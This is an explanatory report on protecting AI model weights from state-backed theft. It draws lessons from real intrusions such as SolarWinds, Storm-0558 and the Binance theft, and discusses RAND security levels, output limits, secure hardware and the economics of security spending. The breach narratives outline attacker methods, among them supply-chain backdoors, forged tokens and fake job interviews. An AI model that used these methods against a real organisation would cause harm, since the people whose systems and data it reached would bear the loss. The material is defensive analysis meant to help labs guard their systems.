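In January 2010, Google announced that attackers in China had broken into its corporate network and stolen intellectual property. Security researchers named the campaign Operation Aurora. It hit more than two dozen companies, but only Google confirmed that it was a victim and publicly blamed China, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a panel of US officials and private experts that investigated major cyber incidents.

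The Aurora group wanted to know where companies kept the code for their login systems, which engineers wrote it, and how the companies stored the keys that prove a login is genuine. An attacker seeking a lab's weights could likewise start by finding the engineers who run its storage and access systems.

Google rebuilt much of its security afterwards. It stopped trusting computers just because they were on its own network, introduced hardware security keys, and began replacing its signing keys automatically where it could. It also started recording most login credentials in a database as it issued them, so a forged one would have no matching record.

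Fourteen years later, Google's researchers linked at least one entity behind the 2023 attack on Microsoft to the Aurora group. If they are right, the same people spent more than a decade looking for ways into the login systems of large technology companies.

### Spy agencies that lost their own tools

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that belonged to the NSA. Other attackers soon used one of them, EternalBlue, in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, which disrupted hospitals, ports and factories around the world. The files were about three years old when the leaks began, and the public still does not know how the group got them.

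That same month the FBI arrested Harold Martin, an NSA contractor who had been taking classified material home for up to two decades. Investigators seized devices holding about 50 terabytes of data, though not all of it was classified. Prosecutors never charged Martin with passing anything on.

The CIA case is better documented. In spring 2016 Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, copied a large collection of the agency's hacking tools and gave it to WikiLeaks, which began publishing it the following March. A CIA task force later found that staff had shared administrator passwords, that the agency had no effective controls on portable drives, and that the system lacked the monitoring needed to detect the theft. The task force could say only that Schulte had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. It also acknowledged that the CIA might still not have known about the theft if he had given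 the files to a state that did not publish them.

The Martin and Schulte cases weaken the argument that weights are safe because the file is so big. Each man may have taken as much data as a frontier model contains, and each could carry drives out of the building instead of sending the data slowly over a monitored internet connection.

The task force also blamed priorities, saying that the CIA's hacking unit had put building new tools ahead of securing its own systems. The CIA has no shareholders or commercial competitors, so it appears that an organisation can neglect security without commercial pressure if it rewards people mainly for what they build.

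### An update that customers trusted

SolarWinds sold software that companies and government agencies used to monitor their networks. Russian intelligence got into the system that turned SolarWinds' source code into a finished product and added a back door there. Starting in March 2020, SolarWinds signed the altered software and sent it out as a normal update.

About 18,000 customers installed a tainted version. The attackers then broke into roughly 100 companies and nine US government agencies. The security firm FireEye uncovered the operation in December while investigating the theft of its own hacking tools. One early clue was an unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's account.

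Careful SolarWinds customers were no safer than careless ones at the first step, because the malicious code came in a software update, and installing updates promptly is normally good practice. An AI lab relies on many suppliers, and requiring two employees to approve any access to the weights would not stop a compromised program that already has permission to read them. The lab would need to limit what each supplier's software can reach and where it can send data. SolarWinds' customers could have done the same, since a monitoring tool rarely needs to contact unknown servers.

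### How one old key opened Microsoft's email

When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, an identity system issues a digital pass, called a token, signed with a secret key. Anyone who has the key can forge tokens. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, a Chinese espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 did this in May and June 2023 with a key from 2016. The group got into email at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China, and the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

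The old key should not have worked, because Microsoft had intended to retire it in March 2021. Microsoft used to replace such keys by hand, but it stopped replacing them that year after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process. It had not yet automated the job for consumer accounts, and nothing alerted staff that an old key was still active.

The key should also have opened only consumer accounts, such as personal Hotmail addresses. Customers had asked for a single place that listed the keys for both consumer and business accounts. Microsoft provided one without properly updating the software that had to tell the keys apart, so some business services, including email, accepted either kind.

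The State Department caught the intrusion with an alert its own staff had written, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi. The alert relied on a detailed log of who had opened which mailbox, which Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence. The activity could have passed for normal, and the alert had raised false alarms before, but the staff investigated anyway. The Commerce Department did not have the premium licence. Microsoft could turn on the extra logging for Commerce after the attack, but had never collected the earlier records.

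Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how the group had obtained the key, including that an insider stole it or that a quantum computer broke the encryption, and was still investigating nine months later. It knew that the same group had been in its corporate network in 2021, using the account of an engineer whose company Microsoft had bought the year before. The group had probably compromised his computer before the purchase. Microsoft suspects that this earlier break-in led to the theft of the key, but it has no direct evidence and lacks the logs to find out.

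### Why the Review Board blamed priorities

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the Microsoft intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". Replacing the old key would have stopped it. Blocking consumer keys from giving access to business accounts would have made it far smaller, and an alarm for tokens that Microsoft had not issued would probably have exposed it.

The Board said that any one of these failings might be understandable, but that together they showed "a corporate culture that deprioritized both enterprise security investments and rigorous risk management". It singled out the decision to stop replacing keys after the outage and the failure to speed up work on the automated system that would have made replacing them safe.

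The incentives behind that decision are easy to understand. An outage annoys customers immediately, and everyone knows whose fault it is. An old key does no harm until someone steals it, and then much of the damage falls on the people whose emails the thief reads. AI labs face a similar choice whenever a security control slows a training run or interrupts a service.

Microsoft charged customers extra for the logs they needed to notice a failure in Microsoft's own system. The Board said cloud companies should stop charging for such logs.

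The Board also criticised what Microsoft told the public. In September 2023 the company wrote that the key had most probably leaked through a crash dump, a snapshot of a computer's memory saved when a program fails. Microsoft soon realised that it had never found a dump containing the key, and it told the Board in November. It did not correct the post until March 2024, after repeated questions, so customers believed for months that Microsoft had found and fixed the flaw.

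The Board's comparison with other cloud companies is the best evidence that Microsoft could have done better. Google, Amazon and Oracle had each built login systems that made a stolen key less useful. For example, Amazon signs each request in a way that authorises only that action. Each safeguard the Board recommended was already in use at at least one major provider, so the safeguards were clearly feasible.

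The comparison has limits. The Board learned about the other companies' systems largely from briefings by those companies, which had an incentive to look good beside a competitor. It also knew which weaknesses the attackers had used, and a mistake looks more obvious once someone has exploited it. But a provider can know without hindsight that it should replace old keys, and Microsoft had planned to replace its own.

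The Board mostly recommended changes in how Microsoft was managed. It wanted the chief executive and directors to publish a security plan with deadlines and hold senior staff accountable for it. It also suggested that Microsoft consider prioritizing security over new cloud features until it had made substantial improvements. Bill Gates had already written to staff in 2002 that they should choose security over new features.

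Microsoft announced a security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, Joyce (2024) wrote as a member of the Board that he had seen the company make a significant effort to fix old systems. However, in January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that Russian intelligence had broken into senior corporate email accounts, and it later said the intruders had also reached some of its source code. A company that size can't repair decades of old software in a few months, so the second breach is weak evidence about whether the programme will work.

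### Money that left without a stolen key

In February 2025 North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. The money was in a "cold" wallet, and moving it required approval from several people using keys on separate offline devices. The hackers took over the computer of a developer at Safe, the company that supplied Bybit's wallet software, and changed the web page that Bybit's staff used. The page showed a routine transfer while the devices signed an instruction that gave the hackers control of the wallet, without the keys ever leaving the devices.

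The theft from Binance in October 2026 was four times larger. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), whose headline is in Singapore dollars, carries a Reuters account of the exchange's own report:

- In June a developer on the wallet team downloaded a tool that hackers had tampered with. Binance discovered this afterwards, replaced the computer and changed the passwords, but the hackers had already learned who worked on the team.
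- In September another engineer, who was looking for a new job, interviewed with a fictitious company and downloaded malicious code.
- On 20 October the hackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the computers of two wallet developers.
- On 29 October they used one developer's computer and the other's credentials to start the theft.

Only a limited number of engineers had direct access to the wallets. A short access list still helps, but the June break-in shows that attackers can find out who is on it and target those people. A lab should assume that a state knows the names of everyone who can copy its weights.

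Binance said in its *Security Incident Update* the next day that it had no evidence of leaked wallet keys. Donnelly (2026), in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened*, used public transaction records to reconstruct how the thieves took the funds without the keys. Binance kept some funds in internet-connected "hot" wallets, where a system signed customers' withdrawals automatically, with no human approval. The thieves got that system to sign their withdrawals too.

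Binance's largest Ethereum wallet held more than $2.5 billion in 64 assets, and emptying it one asset at a time might have drawn attention. A newer Ethereum feature lets a wallet sign an authorization that puts a program in control of it. The authorization must include the number of the wallet's next transaction, which kept changing as customers withdrew money, so the thieves had the wallet sign 50 authorizations with consecutive numbers. One of them matched, and three minutes and 24 seconds later the thieves took $2.53 billion in a single transaction.

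Binance received an internal alert about large transfers and began to respond, but the last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first. Suspending withdrawals did not cancel the note, and changing the keys would not have either. Staff had to build new procedures for revoking it while the theft was under way.

Binance had a recent warning about this method. Donnelly says North Korea took $387 million from another exchange, Bitget, in the same way five weeks earlier. He wrote the day after the Binance theft, before the company explained the break-in, but anyone can check the transactions.

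Keeping a key in secure hardware does little to protect a cryptocurrency exchange if an intruder can get the hardware to sign a transfer. It would protect an AI lab better, because someone who tricks the lab's system into running the model gets answers, and can learn from them, but does not get the weights. A lab's process for legitimately moving weights, for example to a new data centre, is more like a withdrawal from an exchange. An intruder who could add a destination to that process could have the weights sent there without breaking the encryption or defeating the access controls.

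### Was the AI tool the only new element?

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the only new thing about the Binance theft was that the victim had AI. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he lists the other steps, none of which required an AI model: a poisoned software tool, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission.

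This is persuasive as a description of what went wrong. Ordinary precautions could have stopped the attack at several points, and Segal points out that running unknown code on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that staff can delete afterwards, costs nothing. But the hackers may have used AI to write the malicious code or prepare the interview, even if they could have managed without it. Binance also hasn't said publicly what its AI tool did. It might have found passwords, run commands on other computers or answered questions about the network, and each would call for a different fix.

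Segal's company sells a system that looks for suspicious activity in video calls, so he benefits from attention to fake interviews. His most useful suggestion, which doesn't involve his product, is that companies promise in advance not to punish engineers who report running a malicious file during a job interview. Reporting it means admitting to job-hunting, so he thinks that without such a promise companies will hear about these mistakes late or not at all.

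AI labs have more reason than most organizations to worry about this, because their staff use AI agents heavily and constantly hear from recruiters. An agent that can read internal documents and run code on many machines would save an intruder a lot of exploring.

### Secrets that seem to have held

Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on policy, argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* against the view that no one can protect AI systems from a state. The essay points to the root keys of certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for the identity of websites. A stolen root key could be worth billions of dollars, yet these companies routinely protect their keys while billions of people depend on the system every day.

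They manage this partly by rarely using the root key. They keep it offline in tamper-resistant hardware and use it to sign a few lesser keys, which they use day to day and can replace more easily. ICANN protects the master key for the internet's address system in a similar way. About four times a year, several trusted people travel to a secure building, open the safes and use the key in a ceremony that anyone can watch online. In February 2020, ICANN had to postpone a ceremony for several days because a safe would not open.

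A lab cannot copy this arrangement directly, because a model uses its weights to produce every answer. The nearest equivalent would be to keep the strongest model in a closed facility and sell access to a smaller one trained on its outputs. The lab would give up the extra money customers would have paid for the stronger model.

Storing keys in dedicated hardware has also failed to prevent their misuse. The Dutch certificate company DigiNotar kept its signing keys in such hardware, but the hardware was switched on and ready to sign. In 2011 an intruder got it to sign more than 500 fraudulent certificates, some of which were used to spy on Gmail users in Iran.

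Still, the apparent safety of root keys is better evidence of effective security than the lack of reported thefts of model weights. The major browsers now reject certificates that do not appear in public logs, so a thief who used a root key to impersonate a website would leave a trace that anyone could find, whereas one who ran a stolen model privately would leave no such public record.

Brundage's other example is nuclear weapons. Governments have spent billions of dollars on keeping them both secure and ready to launch, and no terrorist has stolen and used one. But model weights are much more like a bomb's design than the bomb itself, because someone can copy them without anything going missing, so the theft may go unnoticed. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union details of the first plutonium bomb while the United States was still building it.

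Offline systems have a mixed record too. The United States and Israel used the Stuxnet worm to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which Iran had gone to great lengths to protect. According to Brundage, the operation reportedly cost about $1 billion, which would match the full budget of an OC5 attack. But stealing several terabytes from the plant would probably have been harder than getting a small program into it, which was all Stuxnet required.

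### What never reaches the record

Case studies like these make attackers seem to succeed more often than they do, because organisations rarely announce the attacks they stop. Binance was an exception. It said it had detected and prevented 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026, AsiaOne reports, though these would not have made the news if the October theft had also failed.

One success in 58 sounds like a good record, but it was enough to lose $6.3 billion. The chance that at least one of 58 independent attempts succeeds depends heavily on how good the defence is against each. If each has a 2 percent chance, which is an illustrative figure, the total is about 69 percent:

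1 − 0.98⁵⁸ ≈ 0.69

Cutting the chance of success per attempt to 0.2 percent reduces the overall chance of a breach to about 11 percent. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from their failures. The hackers behind the break-in that Binance caught in June learned from it whom to target later. The count of 57 also comes from Binance itself, and some of those threats may have been little more than a suspicious email.

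Undetected thefts bias the evidence in the opposite direction, making defences look better than they are. The Microsoft breach nearly went undetected. The stolen key could open almost any account on the email service, but Storm-0558 used it on relatively few, and Microsoft believes the group was weighing its aims against the risk of detection. The breach might have stayed hidden much longer if the group had avoided the State Department, or if the State Department had bought the cheaper licence.

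Nobody knows which of these two biases is larger, so the seven cases can't provide a success rate. They are more useful for showing how a theft can happen, but the record over-represents thefts that are easy to notice, such as those where money is stolen or files are published.

The cases also can't prove that a missing safeguard would have prevented the breach, because there is no comparable list of organisations that had the safeguard and withstood attack. The closest evidence is the Cyber Safety Review Board's review of other cloud companies, which attracted the same sort of attacker and had better controls. No comparable theft of their signing keys is publicly known.

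### How weights differ from keys, money and code

| Question | Signing key | Cryptocurrency | Source code and hacking tools | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much data must leave? | A few kilobytes at most | A short instruction | Anything up to terabytes | Terabytes |
| Will the owner see the loss? | Only if the thief's use of the key stands out | Almost at once | Often not | Often not |
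| Can the owner undo it? | Yes, by replacing the key | Partly | Partly, by fixing the flaws that the thief could exploit | No |
| Must it stay in use? | Everyday keys must; master keys rarely | Some of it must | Developers need it | Constantly, for a model on sale |
| When does it lose its value to the thief? | When the owner replaces it | Not on any schedule | As systems change | As better models become available |

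Microsoft ended Storm-0558's access within days of the State Department's call by cancelling the key, and soon saw the group return to phishing. Binance and its partners froze about $2.85 billion, or 45 percent of the stolen money, because the issuers of some digital currencies can block them. The NSA could not recall its tools, but Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw behind EternalBlue before the worst attacks, which protected those who installed it. A lab has no equivalent of these measures, because a stolen model will still run even if the lab changes every password.

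Prevention is therefore more important for weights than for keys, and a fast response is useful only while the attacker is still copying the file out. Brundage is right that the weights' size gives the defender an advantage, because a data centre can let a model's answers through and put a "speed limit" on other traffic.

The seven cases suggest how strict such a limit would have to be. The table shows the highest average speed at which data could leak without a thief getting all of a one-terabyte file before the defender reacts. The file size is illustrative, and the limits rise in proportion to it.

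| If the lab reacted as slowly as | Time | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| Binance, from first transfer to last | 4 hours | 556 megabits per second |
| Microsoft's customers, to the first alert | 1 month | 3 megabits per second |
| SolarWinds' customers, after the tainted update | 9 months | 0.34 megabits per second |
| The CIA, until WikiLeaks published | 11 months | 0.28 megabits per second |

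The last three speeds are much slower than a home internet connection. A lab that sends customers a trillion tokens a day, at roughly four bytes each, sends out about 370 megabits per second of ordinary answers. It could not cap its total traffic at 3 megabits per second and still serve those customers, so it has to tell real answers from stolen data hidden among them. It would also have to close the routes that bypass the network, since none of these limits would have affected Schulte's portable drives.

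The lab would probably have to notice the theft by itself, too. The State Department and FireEye raised the alarm because the attackers had targeted their own emails and tools. A lab's customers would lose nothing when someone copied the weights, so they would have no reason to look for a theft.

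## What would protection against a state cost a lab?

To protect its weights from a state, a lab would have to change its buildings, its chips and how its researchers work. Guards and shielded rooms mostly cost money. Isolated networks and strict vetting also slow research, sales or hiring, which may worry a company more when its rivals are only a few months behind.

### What changes between SL3 and SL5

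At SL3, a lab mainly reduces the number of people and programs that can access the weights. At SL4 and SL5, RAND moves all critical protections from software into hardware, because a state may have many zero-days. The table shows the main differences in RAND's 2024 benchmarks.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | A few centrally managed locations | Physically separate machines with a few defined connections | A completely isolated network, or special tamper-proof hardware |
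| Limit on data leaving | On some research tools | On every network connection, in hardware | On everything that leaves the isolated network, discs and paper included |
| Equipment | Reputable suppliers | Security audit of all hardware | Made in-house or recommended by, for example, national security agencies |
| Site | Locks or guards at all times | More guards; no phones or laptops near the machines | Several armed guards; nobody works alone |
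| Staff with access | Screening every six months | A reliability programme like the one for US nuclear weapons staff | Physical protection and counterintelligence support |
| Security team | 24 people or 5% of staff, whichever is more | About 100 people | No separate figure |
| Independent layers of defence | 2 | 4 | 8 |

An independent layer should still hold if every other layer fails. A lab at SL5 also has to keep all the controls from the lower levels.

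RAND's experts disagreed about what the top levels require. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some also said weights could not be secure unless access was cut to the low tens of people, which others called unnecessary or unrealistic. In RAND's own SL3 example, 20 people can copy the weights and 50 can work with them directly on an isolated network.

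### How an output limit buys time

A limit on outgoing data sets a minimum time for copying the weights:

minimum time = file size ÷ permitted rate

The table applies this to a one-terabyte file, using limits that RAND gives as examples.

| Limit | Level | Minimum time to copy the file |
|---|---|---|
| 400 kilobytes an hour from one research server | SL3 | 285 years |
| 1 gigabyte a month for each of 50 researchers | SL3 | 20 months, using all 50 accounts |
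| 5% of the file's size per year, across all network connections | SL4 | 20 years |
| 50 gigabytes a month from an isolated network | SL5 | 20 months |

Defenders can use this time to notice the theft and stop it before the thief has the whole file. Compression shortens the time, so RAND advises setting limits as if the file were at least ten times smaller.

RAND's SL3 examples are not quite consistent. The 50 researchers' quotas add up to 60 percent of a one-terabyte file each year, but RAND also suggests a ceiling of 1 percent a year for this kind of access. The quotas would meet that ceiling only if the file were at least 60 terabytes.

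At SL5, several people have to approve anything that leaves the isolated network, although the SL5 limit looks looser than the SL4 limit. Each disc can hold no more than a hundredth of the weights, so a thief would have to get at least 100 discs past the reviewers.

Some of RAND's experts called output limits an extremely useful tool that would barely affect legitimate work. Others said the limits were ineffective and would do severe harm. For a researcher reading text, the arithmetic favours the optimists, since 400 kilobytes an hour is about 75,000 words. (Charts and raw data from inside the model would use up the allowance much faster.)

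Limiting outgoing data is unlikely to be enough for a lab with many customers. A limit of five percent of a terabyte per year allows about 34 million tokens a day, at four bytes each. A lab that sells a trillion tokens a day would need about 29,000 separate installations, each with its own copy of the weights and its own limit. RAND says more research is needed to set the threshold. A lab of that size would also have to inspect its outgoing data, or use hardware that can't release the weights at all.

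### What has to start years ahead

The first draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* came out in March 2026. The SL5 Task Force, which wrote it, is a non-profit group that includes security staff from frontier labs, government specialists and data-centre companies. The group wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

The draft has 43 controls in 10 families, and 20 of the controls concern communications or the supply chain. It covers only measures with long lead times, so a lab that met all 43 would still need many others to reach SL5.

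Construction is one reason to start early. The draft bases its building requirements on the US intelligence community's rules for rooms that hold secret material. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier shielded against radio signals, with windows only where safety codes require them. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind someone else. All equipment is wired, and microphones and cameras for video calls stay outside.

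Getting suitable chips also takes years. At SL5, an AI chip must prevent its host computer from reading the chip's memory, encrypt the data it sends to other chips, and run only approved code. Manufacturers must include these features before finalising a design, so a lab can't add them to chips it has already bought. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the computer's main processor for part of this protection, according to the draft, and commercial chip security generally doesn't cover physical attacks.

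A lab also needs time to build a vetting system. The draft sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity, with people rechecked every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only people at the highest level may enter the secure areas unescorted, and they must always go in pairs. The task force is unsure whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help.

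The weights would stay in "enclaves" inside a larger network that has no outside connections. Only tested and signed code could run in an enclave, and nobody could write or change code there interactively. Experiments that don't need direct access to the weights could run elsewhere on the network under looser rules. This is a sensible compromise because it limits the worst delays to work that does need that access.

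Each enclave has to fit in a single building, and any transfer above the output limit has to travel on encrypted discs or drives. That could rule out training one model across several sites. The task force speculates that sites might exchange updates by courier once a day. It has not yet set the output limits.

### Hardware that runs a model without releasing it

*AI Security Priorities*, the July 2026 research agenda, proposes a "secure weight module", a sealed device that stores the weights and does all the model's calculations inside. The lab would check electronically that the device was genuine, then load the weights into memory that accepts them only once. After that, the device would receive requests and send answers. It would have no operating system and no general-purpose commands that an intruder could use to copy the weights. If someone tried to open it, it would detect the attempt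 and erase its secrets.

The closest existing technology is confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of a processor. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step, and Microsoft is working on it with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic. But even the best versions rely on dozens of other components, and a flaw in any of them could expose the weights. A secure weight module would have far fewer parts to attack, and engineers might be able to prove mathematically that some of its protections work.

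No such module exists yet. Leading firms expect to need 18 months to four years to develop tamper resistance that could withstand a state, and the complete module is probably several years from production. The agenda suggests aiming for a performance loss of less than 10 percent. A lab that spent, say, $10 billion a year on running its models would have to spend about $1.1 billion more to make up for a loss of 10 percent:

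$10 billion ÷ 0.9 ≈ $11.1 billion

The proposed design runs only finished models, so the lab would have to protect the weights some other way during training. The design also would not stop distillation, because customers would still receive the model's answers.

### The bill

The only published estimate of SL5's cost is very rough. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo says full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. He proposes that the government first test the technology at small pilot sites that run models but don't train them.

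That price probably includes a lot that a lab would buy anyway, since any large AI data centre is expensive. A lab deciding whether to adopt SL5 needs to know how much the security adds, but Nevo gives no separate figure for it. If security made up, say, a tenth of the cost of a $30 billion site, it would add $3 billion.

Security staff would be cheap by comparison. If each of the 100 people on RAND's SL4 team cost an illustrative $1 million a year, the team would cost $100 million a year, about 1 percent of Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

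Estimates of time are easier to find:

| Goal | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | About one year | *AI Security Priorities* |
| SL4 | Two to three years | *AI Security Priorities* |
| SL5 | At least five years, with government support | *AI Security Priorities* |
| Being able to adopt SL5 | By 2028 or 2029, plus six months to switch it on | *SL5 Standard for AI Security* |
| A national programme to make SL5 possible | Two to three years | Nevo |

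Five years from July 2026 is mid-2031, about two years after the task force's later target date. The task force's date is a goal, while the five years is meant as a forecast, though the agenda doesn't explain how it was reached. Nevo, a senior author of that agenda, also wrote the faster plan, which assumes a major push by the US government. The earlier dates therefore look more like what an unusually determined effort might achieve.

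Nobody appears to have published a price for SL4, a year of running an SL5 site, or staff vetting. There is also no public measurement of how much SL5 would slow a lab down.

### The drag

The table gives rough ratings of the effects of some of the main controls, based on how each control works, because measurements are not available.

| Control | Experiments | Serving customers | Hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
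| Guards, alarms and double doors | Little effect | None | None |
| Logs that nobody can edit | Little effect | None | None |
| A 24-hour wait before changing code that handles the weights | Small delays | Small delays | None |
| Only signed code near the weights | Large for people who study or retrain the model | Slower updates | None |
| No outside network connections | Large | Prevents normal online service | Harder to offer remote work |
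| One building per enclave | Large for the biggest training runs | None | None |
| Strict vetting and limits on later jobs | Delays when staff change roles | None | Large |

A lab could adopt the first three without much disruption. Signed code is harder, because many popular tools for debugging a model or studying how it works give the user full access to the weights. RAND also expects that common machine-learning software would fail a strict SL4 review, since it depends on many other programs. The lab would have to secure that software or write its own.

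Some of the strongest warnings about lost productivity come from Thiergart (2025), a leader of the SL5 Task Force. In *Security*, a talk given ten months before the draft standard, she said that dividing information into strict compartments, as US agencies do, would have "prohibitive productivity costs". She also said that government clearances take too long, many technical staff are not US citizens, and engineers would refuse to move to a data centre in the desert. These were her impressions from dealing with the labs, but she had good access to them and no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty of her own project.

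The draft standard, which she co-wrote, avoids some of these problems. It uses private vetting instead of government clearances, and lets staff work from an office in San Francisco if it meets the same building rules.

In the talk, Thiergart also asked whether a lab could keep running models for users at all under SL5. The draft allows this inside the company but gives the public no way to connect to the model. The draft is mainly meant for a lab that is close to automating its own research, whose best model might be worth more in-house than on sale. SL5 would be much more expensive for a lab that still depends on selling its best model.

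Even a moderate slowdown could erase a lab's lead. Suppose SL5 made research 25 percent slower, which is again only an illustration. In a year the lab would do nine months' work, leaving it three months behind. That is about how far the best public model is currently ahead of the best open-weight one. A 5 percent slowdown would mean a delay of less than three weeks. A company could reasonably agree to spend billions on security and still reject a control that slowed its researchers by a quarter.

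### Is it worth trying?

Brundage uses the half-joking name "security doomers" for people who think that labs can't stop a state, or that trying would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He takes their case seriously. AI systems depend on a huge amount of complex hardware and software, and an attacker needs only one way in. A lab that halved its speed, or annoyed its researchers until they left for a competitor, would soon fall behind the frontier. Requiring security clearances for everyone would exclude many of the foreign researchers on whom American labs rely, and so could destroy the lead that the clearances were meant to protect.

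He proposes that labs stop trying to keep most research ideas secret and concentrate on protecting the weights. A lab could make the weights very difficult to copy without changing how most of its staff work, and it could save the strictest controls for its most sensitive models. He expects the cost to fall as labs share designs and get more practice.

This is a good reply to the argument about clearances, because most staff would not need a clearance. The draft standard also supports it, since a lab protecting only weights and encryption keys can follow fewer of the building rules than one also protecting its ideas.

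It is less convincing about experiments, because training a model and studying its internal workings both require direct access to the weights and are central to a frontier lab's research. Brundage also relies on hardware improving. When he wrote, confidential computing could not yet handle full-size models, and he named it as one of two priorities for investment. If a lab protected only its weights, a state with good engineers might steal its ideas instead.

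Pessimists may well be right about OC5 attackers, but that is a weak reason to stop at SL3. SL4 is meant to stop most of a state's routine operations, and if it worked, a state would have to make the theft one of its few top priorities. Nobody can settle whether the pessimists are right about OC5 until a lab builds an SL5 system and a government team tries to break into it.

For SL5, Nevo and the task force both recommend preparing now and turning on full protection only when a model needs it. A lab would pay for the buildings and chips early but delay most of the slowdown in research, though it might then wait too long to turn on the protection. Nevo suggests that models found to be critical only after training could be moved to the pilot sites, but that wouldn't help if someone had already stolen a copy.

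## Why might a lab spend too little on security?

A lab that spends more on security pays the full cost but gets only part of the benefit, because a theft of its weights could also hurt people outside the company. A simple economic model gives an idea of how large the underspending could be. It starts with a firm that bears all of its own losses.

### The Gordon–Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, consider a firm with one set of information to protect. Without extra spending, an attack succeeds with probability v and costs the firm L. (Strictly, L is the loss multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks at all. The examples here assume that someone does.) If the firm spends z on extra security, the probability of a breach falls to S(z,v). The firm wants to minimise its total expected cost:

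z + S(z,v) × L

In the model, more spending always lowers the risk, but each extra dollar lowers it less than the one before. The firm should therefore stop when one more dollar would reduce its expected loss by one dollar.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that S = v ÷ (z + 1), with z in billions of dollars. The first billion halves the risk, and it takes another two billion to halve it again. If v is 0.2 and a theft would cost the lab $20 billion, the best amount to spend is $1 billion:

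z = √(v × L) − 1 = √(0.2 × 20) − 1 = 1

This leaves a 10 percent risk of theft. The lab's total expected cost falls from $4 billion to $3 billion, made up of $1 billion for security and $2 billion in expected losses. A second billion would not be worth spending, because it would cut expected losses by only about $670 million.

### Where the 37 percent rule comes from

Gordon and Loeb tried two broad families of formulas for S and found that, in both, a firm should never spend more than 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the loss it would expect without extra security. In the example, that expected loss is $4 billion, and the lab spends 25 percent of it, the highest share possible with the example's formula.

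Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, proved that the rule holds whenever each extra dollar cuts the remaining risk by no larger a percentage than the dollar before. This is a natural pattern for a firm that buys independent protections and starts with the best value. The proof is short. Let R be the expected loss that remains after the firm has spent the best amount, z. The last dollar saves one dollar, so it cuts the remaining loss by a fraction 1/R. Every earlier dollar cut it by at least that fraction, so the original expected loss, vL, must be at least R × e^(z/R). Rearranging gives:

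z ≤ vL × (z/R) × e^(−z/R) ≤ vL ÷ e

The last step works because x × e^(−x) is never more than 1/e.

The 37 percent rule fails when a fixed sum can remove a threat completely. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* presents cases that satisfy all the original assumptions and justify spending up to 50 percent of the expected loss. Relaxing one technical condition raises the figure to nearly 100 percent. In the extreme cases, risk falls to zero in almost a straight line as spending rises, so each dollar reduces it by about as much as the last. The firm should then pay for the whole fix as long as it costs less than the expected loss. Hardware that cannot release a model's weights might be a fix of this kind, so 37 percent is not a safe ceiling for a lab's budget.

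Two of Gordon and Loeb's other assumptions fit AI labs badly. They assume that extra security has no fixed cost, because the firm already has some staff and controls to build on. Much of SL5 does have a fixed cost, since a half-shielded building gives no protection. In the example, the lab gains only a net $1 billion by spending the best amount, so it would do better to spend nothing if there were a fixed cost above $1 billion. Gordon and Loeb also exclude national assets and catastrophic losses, partly because a firm that faces ruin would pay more than the expected loss to avoid the risk.

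The original Gordon-Loeb model covers one period and one threat, though *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends it to attacks that arrive in clusters. The Gordon-Loeb model is more useful for identifying who has a reason to spend than for setting a budget.

Gordon and Loeb also found that a firm may do best to neglect its most vulnerable secrets. In one of their examples, with $400,000 at stake, extra security is worth buying only if the chance of a breach without it is between about 10 and 70 percent. Above that range, protection costs too much for what it achieves. They mention that a firm's plan to sell part of its business can leak from too many places to be worth guarding. The same may be true of some of a lab's research ideas.

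### Losses that fall on other people

Now suppose that the theft would cost everyone $180 billion in total, including the lab's $20 billion. The same formula gives a much higher figure for the best amount to spend:

z = √(0.2 × 180) − 1 = 5

| Spending on security | Risk of theft | Total cost to the lab | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | $4 billion | $36 billion |
| $1 billion | 10% | $3 billion | $19 billion |
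| $5 billion | 3.3% | $5.7 billion | $11 billion |

Each total is the spending plus the expected loss. Raising the budget from $1 billion to $5 billion would save $8 billion overall but leave the lab $2.7 billion worse off. Careful, well-informed managers could therefore refuse the increase if they counted only the company's own money.

In 2015, Gordon and colleagues added such externalities to the model and showed that counting other people's losses raises the best level of spending by at most 37 percent of those expected losses (summarised in *Investing in Cybersecurity*, Gordon, Loeb and Zhou, 2016). Here that limit is about $12 billion, and the actual increase is $4 billion.

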